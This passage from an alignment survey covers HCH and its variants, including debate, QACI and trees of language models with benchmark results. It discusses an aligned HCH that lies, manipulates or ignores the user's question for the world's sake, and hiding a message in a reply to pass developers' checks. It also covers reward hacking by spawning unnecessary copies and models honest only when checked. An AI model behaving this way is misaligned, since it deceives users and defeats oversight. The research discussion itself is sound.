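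Hubinger's argument also depends on how much each copy sees. Another reader pointed out that copies who see only a few words at a time may be unable to do anything complex without running arbitrary programs, which Hubinger wanted to forbid. Hubinger replied that he doubted such copies could do much and thought people need to see more. His copies would then be what Saunders calls high-bandwidth overseers. They would have the common sense his argument requires, but a harmful message could also corrupt them.

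### An agent that may not answer the question

Even a tree that works perfectly might not do what its user asks. Shimi reports that Joe Collman first made this argument about debate. Suppose the rules tell the judge to pick the better answer to the question, but he cares more about which decision would be best for the world. One debater answers the question, which is about something minor. The other ignores it and describes a cure for a type of cancer. The judge has now read about the cure whichever debater wins, but if he rewards the one who described it, future debaters will learn to volunteer equally valuable information. He has the same reason to reward such debaters every time, so the system gradually stops answering questions.

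The same could happen in HCH if Hugh is altruistic. Shimi takes this as a test of HCH as a definition, because we would expect an enlightened judgment about a question to answer that question. Hugh's concern for the world seems a good reason to choose him, but it would make HCH fail the test.

A philosophy student's paper on HCH described it as a trustworthy tool that makes a serious effort to answer, then stops, and won't mislead us if the person it imitates wouldn't. A commenter replied that HCH is an agent, because H, the person it imitates, is an agent. If HCH is successfully aligned, the commenter argued, it will lie, manipulate or refuse to answer exactly when a human researcher would if he had enormous computing power and as much time as he wanted.

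In his example, someone asks Hugh for the capital of France, and Hugh knows that replying "42" will save the world and any other reply will doom it. Hugh replies "42", and we would want him to. In more ordinary cases, the user may have asked the wrong question. If answering the best question HCH can think of would improve the world 1,000 times as much as correctly answering the user's question, an aligned HCH answers the best question instead. It might get to the user's question only after 100,000 more important ones.

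The commenter also thought the student had confused values with goals. A person who wouldn't do something today might do it if he had a trillion dollars. Hugh at the top of an enormous tree is in a similar position. He may still value honesty, but he now knows far more about what a lie would achieve.

The student answered that people mostly want HCH as a research assistant for building a better system later. A meek assistant, one that works on any question it gets, even a poor one, would be good enough for that. The commenter agreed that such an assistant would be fine, but had seen no argument that training would produce one. HCH is supposed to be safe because it imitates a person, and a meek HCH would have to stop imitating him whenever he would rather do something else. Developers could reject every reply that strays from the task, but a Hugh desperate to communicate "42" would look for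 a way to hide it in a reply that passed. The stakes might also rise very suddenly. Answering a question that completes the design of a powerful AI could have an enormous effect on the world, and that is when the developers would most need Hugh to keep to his task.

The argument that HCH can't be more honest than Hugh seems right, but it is less clear that every good Hugh would deceive us. Some people keep to a role even when they could do more good by abandoning it. For example, a court interpreter might accurately translate testimony that she believes will free a guilty man. Developers could look for someone like her. The commenter also noted that in practice H would probably be a group of researchers with software and outside advisers, and such a group could have its own rules. But no one has observed whether people would keep to a role with millions of years of thought to draw on and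 the fate of the world at stake.

The student also proposed a restriction under which the copies would decline questions about politics and decision theory, because such questions might lead some of them to reconsider their goals. A critic asked whether we would then have to give up HCH's help with moral and social progress. The student thought so, at least for the first system. The restriction might make HCH safer to build, but HCH would no longer give Hugh's enlightened judgment on the questions where he most needs it.

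### A model of computation

Researchers who treat HCH as a model of computation don't consider Hugh's honesty. They replace him with a program or an oracle with known properties, and can then prove what the tree can compute and what resources it needs. Shimi jokingly suggests calling this version OCO, for "Oracles Consulting OCO".

This approach has produced the firmest results about HCH, including Hubinger's on complexity classes. Some of the work can baffle readers who have one of the other readings in mind and expect an account of good judgment. For example, Abram Demski says almost nothing about the person in the tree when he compares HCH with logical induction, which is reasonable in a study of what the tree computes.

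Results about the program are hard to apply to Hugh. Christiano assumes Hugh is cooperative, intelligent and reasonable, and Shimi thinks defining these words exactly may be as hard as defining good judgment or human values. We may therefore learn little about a tree of people from a proof about a program that never makes mistakes.

Demski suggested an assumption about the person in HCH, based on the idea of a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together are certain to lose him money. If Hugh says that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely, he should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. He would spend $1.20 and get back exactly one dollar. Demski wondered what would follow if human deliberation always eventually found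 and corrected any such inconsistency that a computer could find efficiently. HCH might then have some of the guarantees that logical induction has, such as good reasons to trust its own later opinions. This assumption is much weaker than assuming good judgment in general, and psychologists could at least test parts of it.

### Later uses of the ideal

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) reuses the idea of a person who thinks for a day with help from himself. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* (2023) groups some QACI posts under the heading of long reflection and CEV. Long reflection is an extended period of careful thought before anyone makes lasting decisions.

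Before it starts working, an AI sends its user a large file of random data. The user thinks about the file for a day and sends back another file. The AI's goal then depends on what the user would have replied if he had received a different file. The first imagined file might ask for a mathematical description of human values, to use as the AI's goal. The user works on this for a day and writes his progress in his reply, which becomes the file he receives on the next imagined day. This continues until a reply begins with an agreed phrase and gives the finished description.

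As in Christiano's 2012 formalization, nobody has to run the imagined process, because the AI can estimate its result. The real exchange ends before the AI starts to act, so the AI can't influence the person whose answers it has to predict. Leake expected most users to call on themselves one day after another, much as in Ought's iteration scheme, but a reply can also request another arrangement, such as 50 parallel days. The files can contain software, so later copies can get tools as well as notes.

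Asked why she didn't use strong HCH, Leake said she wouldn't know how to design such a scheme. In QACI, the user can design one himself during the imagined days, taking as long as he needs. This moves the problem to a person with more time, which HCH was also supposed to provide.

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* tries to write the plan as mathematics. One difficulty is that the AI can't be certain who the user is or what he would say. Suppose it gives 60% probability to a description of him under which action A scores 10 and action B scores 9, and 40% to another under which A scores −100 and B still scores 9. If it used only the likelier description, it would choose A. Leake wants it to average over both, weighted by probability, which gives A a score of −34 and B a score of 9, so it chooses B.

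A reader pointed out that averaging also includes bad descriptions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has found a description whose replies are malicious. If scores have no limit, those replies could include a score of a million for a harmful action. Weighted at 5%, that score adds 50,000 to the action's average, more than enough to outweigh the scores from all the other descriptions. The reader suggested choosing one description at random, which would be safe 95% of the time. He also noticed that a user who can refer to the whole process in his reply might answer with one minus whatever the process outputs. HCH has the same problem with an H who always reverses the machine's answer.

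Other plans have also included HCH. One design, called LCDT, is for an AI that ignores its own influence on other agents. Such an AI could be used to simulate HCH instead of acting in the world. A critic found this use more plausible than having the AI act directly, but didn't see how to prevent the AI from creating new agents as part of the simulation.

In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, Christiano noted that Jan Leike's approach, like iterated amplification, divides tasks and trains stronger models step by step. But Leike's approach depends on whether a team of weaker systems can catch a stronger one that tries to get something harmful past them, whereas the argument for iterated amplification depends on HCH being good. Christiano called work on dividing tasks a core part of the default approach at all the major AI companies. He thought that iterated amplification and debate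 were unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he said he was working on.

By 2025, researchers were applying the language of idealized judgment to AI models as well as to people. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, compares the CEV of the company's model Claude 3 Opus with that of a median human and calls the choice between them a close call. Another writer went further and argued that an aligned model can help align its successor, which can help align the next, and that Claude 3 Opus shows we already have the first. Hubinger's argument from a tree of people doesn't support a chain that starts with a model. Relying on such a chain requires separate evidence that the model means well and would still mean well after as much further thought as people once imagined giving Hugh.

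## Trees of language models compared with HCH

A language model can take Hugh's place at every node. If M is the model, the defining equation becomes A(Q) = Mᴬ(Q), and most of the earlier points about depth, budgets, pointers and endless chains still apply. Developers can also run such a tree, at least with a limit on its depth, because a program can copy M exactly and pause each copy while it waits for an answer. But the argument that HCH is safe because it consists of people doesn't apply to a tree of models.

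### Summarizing a book in pieces

OpenAI built an early tree of this kind, in which people still judged the work at individual nodes. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. They describe the method as a form of iterated amplification, except that the way of splitting the task is fixed and training starts at the bottom of the tree.

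GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, summarized the results in groups of up to eight, and wrote one summary of the book from those. The tree had about 200 + 20 + 3 + 1 = 224 nodes, with three levels below the top. Each node also received as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit, to give context for passages late in the book. Copies in weak HCH don't receive their neighbours' output.

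For a node sampled from the tree, a person either wrote a summary or chose the better of two that the model had written. The researchers used these choices to train the model further. Reading and summarizing a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as the task at one node. To save this time, people judged each summary only against the text the model had received, not the whole book.

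This let mistakes through. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person judging the summary one level up would have seen the proposal stated as fact. Wu and colleagues considered letting people and models look back at the original text, as pointers would allow, but their models couldn't read enough text at once.

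"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its system on 40 popular books from 2020, each read by two people. On a scale from 1 to 7, over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. Summaries of full books scored lower than the work at any single level because they accumulated errors from every level.

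Training on just one second-level node and the passages below it worked about as well as training on the whole tree. That fits the idea of one H who can work at any node, but it may also mean that the training at higher levels wasn't very good. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

A program did all the splitting for OpenAI's model, as in Christiano's 2018 experiment with puzzles. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves the splitting to the model. The system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming session. The top model receives only the text's length and a short piece of its beginning. It writes code to read parts of the text, send them to other models and save the replies in new variables. The variable holding the text works like a pointer in strong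 HCH. With one short loop, the model can send thousands of sub-questions that H would have to write one at a time.

When GPT-5 is at the top of the tree, the cheaper GPT-5-mini answers the sub-questions, so the nodes aren't all copies of one another. The tests with Qwen3-Coder, an open model, are closer to HCH in this respect.

The researchers varied the depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the model has the variable and can write code but can't call another model. This setting separates the benefit of the pointer from that of the copies. At depth 1, the model can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls can also write code and call other models. The scores below are out of 100.

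| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries in a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
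| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, computer code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

The 1,000 documents were too long for GPT-5 to read at once, and nearly all of its improvement on them came from the variable. Copies helped most on the task where the answer depended on almost every pair of entries. Each extra level of copies raised GPT-5's score on that task, though it had only 20 questions. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 scored 56, 67, 70 and 71 at depths 0 to 3, so the first level of copies added far more than the next two.

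Qwen3-Coder averaged about 43 at depths 0 and 1 and slightly less at depths 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent coding mistakes, which deeper trees spread to more nodes.

Costs were moderate on average but varied a lot. A question about pairs cost 16 cents with GPT-5 alone and 39 cents at depth 3. A labelling question cost 14 cents with GPT-5 alone and $1.10 at depth 2, where the standard deviation was $3.25, so a few runs must have been very expensive. The researchers also had to tell Qwen3-Coder not to make too many calls, because otherwise it made thousands for basic tasks.

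In another of their tests, success depended heavily on knowing how to split a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems made of connected parts, a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with one level of calls. When the prompt included hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6%. The model could evidently solve more of the pieces than it identified on its own.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that depth made the results worse. Alone, both models could always find a phrase hidden in a long text. DeepSeek's score fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345 seconds. Kimi's score fell to 90% at both depths. In one failure, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text and answered with 2, 8,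 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. One of the nodes may have received the question without enough of the text to understand it.

On the labelling task, DeepSeek scored 0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. The 0% is misleading because the model had found answers but written them in the wrong format. Wang ran each setting only once, on just 20 questions, so the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to less than two questions. The increase in time is much clearer evidence against deep trees than the drop in score.

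### Training one model for every node

Most of these models had no special training in delegation. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to work at every node, which makes their system the closest of the three to HCH. A node can do its task alone or write tasks for new copies of itself. Each copy starts with a fresh context and does not persist after returning its result, as in weak HCH.

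During training, a node receives a reward for solving its own task and can receive a bonus for the share of its children that solve theirs. With a bonus weight of 0.4, a node that succeeds and has three successful children out of four gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The researchers also tried rewarding the number of successful children instead of the share. Ten successful children would bring the total to 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, so the model learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate soon fell. A copy of Hugh makes unnecessary calls only when he misjudges what he needs, but this model made them because they increased its reward.

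The table compares the trained tree with a single agent that the researchers trained without copies. Steps and times are averages over tasks that both could solve.

| Task | Depth limit in the test | Score, single agent | Score, tree | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making items in a game, hard recipes | 12 | 20% | 88% | 252 → 694 | 180 → 73 |
| Research questions on the web | 4 | 24% | 40% | 5 → 121 | 13 → 233 |
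| Questions about long game transcripts | 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7 → 62 | 13 → 175 |

In the game, some ingredients must first be made from other ingredients. The researchers trained both systems only on medium recipes, which had four to six stages, while hard recipes had seven to nine. The single agent could fit the whole task in its context, so the tree's advantage didn't come only from having more context. On the transcripts, the advantage did come partly from having more context, because the single agent had trained with a context too small to read them and had learned to rely on quick text searches.

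The tree was faster in the game because 84% of its calls to copies ran at the same time. In web research, only 1.6% did, because most questions depended on an earlier answer. The running time of cousin_it's imagined tree also depended on how many calls could run at the same time.

It is harder to tell whether more than one level helped. Nearly all the successful transcript runs used one level. In the game, the tree went deeper for harder recipes and sometimes exceeded the six-level limit from its training. In web research, the tree used four levels on average for the questions only it solved, against 2.9 for those the single agent also solved. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the tree does better by spending more computation on harder questions. But the tree might delegate more on hard questions whether or not delegating helps, and comparing it with a single agent can't show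 what the fourth level added. The web test also had only 50 questions, and the tree took about 23 times as many steps as the single agent, which might also have done better with that much extra work.

### How closely the trees match

| | HCH | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at each node | A person | GPT-3 after further training | GPT-5 or Qwen3-Coder | A Qwen model trained to delegate |
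| Same at every node | Yes | Yes | Not with GPT-5 | Yes |
| Levels below the top | No limit | Usually 3 | 0 to 3 | Up to 2, 4 or 12, depending on the task |
| Who decides the branching | H | A fixed program | The model | The model |
| Limit on each node | Thinking time | 2,048 tokens | 272,000 tokens for GPT-5 | 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and a number of steps |
| How text reaches a node | Whole in weak HCH, by pointer in strong HCH | Whole | As a variable, but whole at the bottom | As a variable for long transcripts |
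| Who checks the work | Whoever asked | People, at sampled nodes | The benchmark's answer key | An exact test or another model |

Other recent systems are each closer to HCH in one respect. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model in which a child reads only the text of its own subproblem and passes back only an answer, as in weak HCH. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), an agent can pass everything it has seen to a copy by reference. In one run, 69 agents in a row each handed over to a new copy and passed on the complete history. The seventieth needed information from lectures that earlier copies had read, so it searched the history by name and answered correctly one turn later. Fast searching makes a large external memory more practical for models than it was for Ought's players, at least when the copy knows what to search for.

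Designers of these systems must also handle chains that never end. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) leaves the output undefined if the top node never returns an answer, and its experiments limit the number of steps. *LCM* (2026) has no depth limit but requires each nested task to be smaller than the one it came from, much as Kennaway suggested for HCH. Its tests had no runaway chains, but "smaller" is as hard to define for a programming job as it was for Hugh's questions.

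A child's work is also hard to check when its parent has just invented the task, because there is no answer key. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), the parent writes a short list of criteria before the child starts, so that the parent can't adjust them to suit the result. But parent and child are the same model, so if it is wrong about what a good answer requires, it may write criteria that contain the mistake and then produce work that meets them.

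### What the scores can't show

The game result is good evidence that factored cognition works when a task splits neatly into subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, whereas real work often requires different kinds of subtasks. None of the tests in this section closely resembles Christiano's physics textbook example.

Failures are even harder to interpret. Qwen3-Coder's mistakes in deep trees suggest a weakness in the model that better training might fix and a careful person might not share. But one participant in an online discussion of iterated amplification argued that HCH is limited too, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. If nobody has measured something, a deeper tree may not help, whether it consists of people or models.

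Researchers can't use these scores to test the assumption that the person in HCH means well. Benchmarks use questions whose answers somebody can check, while Christiano wanted HCH for questions that people can't answer unaided. A model that answered honestly only when someone could check its answers would get the same score as one that always answered honestly. OpenAI's work on book summaries comes closest to keeping a person's judgment in the tree, because people provided the examples and preferences used to train the model at individual nodes. But the people judging the upper nodes relied on summaries they hadn't checked.

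A tree can still make a model easier to oversee if the messages in the tree are in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who finds a suspicious fact in a book summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage. Gandhi and colleagues reward the model only for success at the tasks, which does not directly train it to keep its messages readable.
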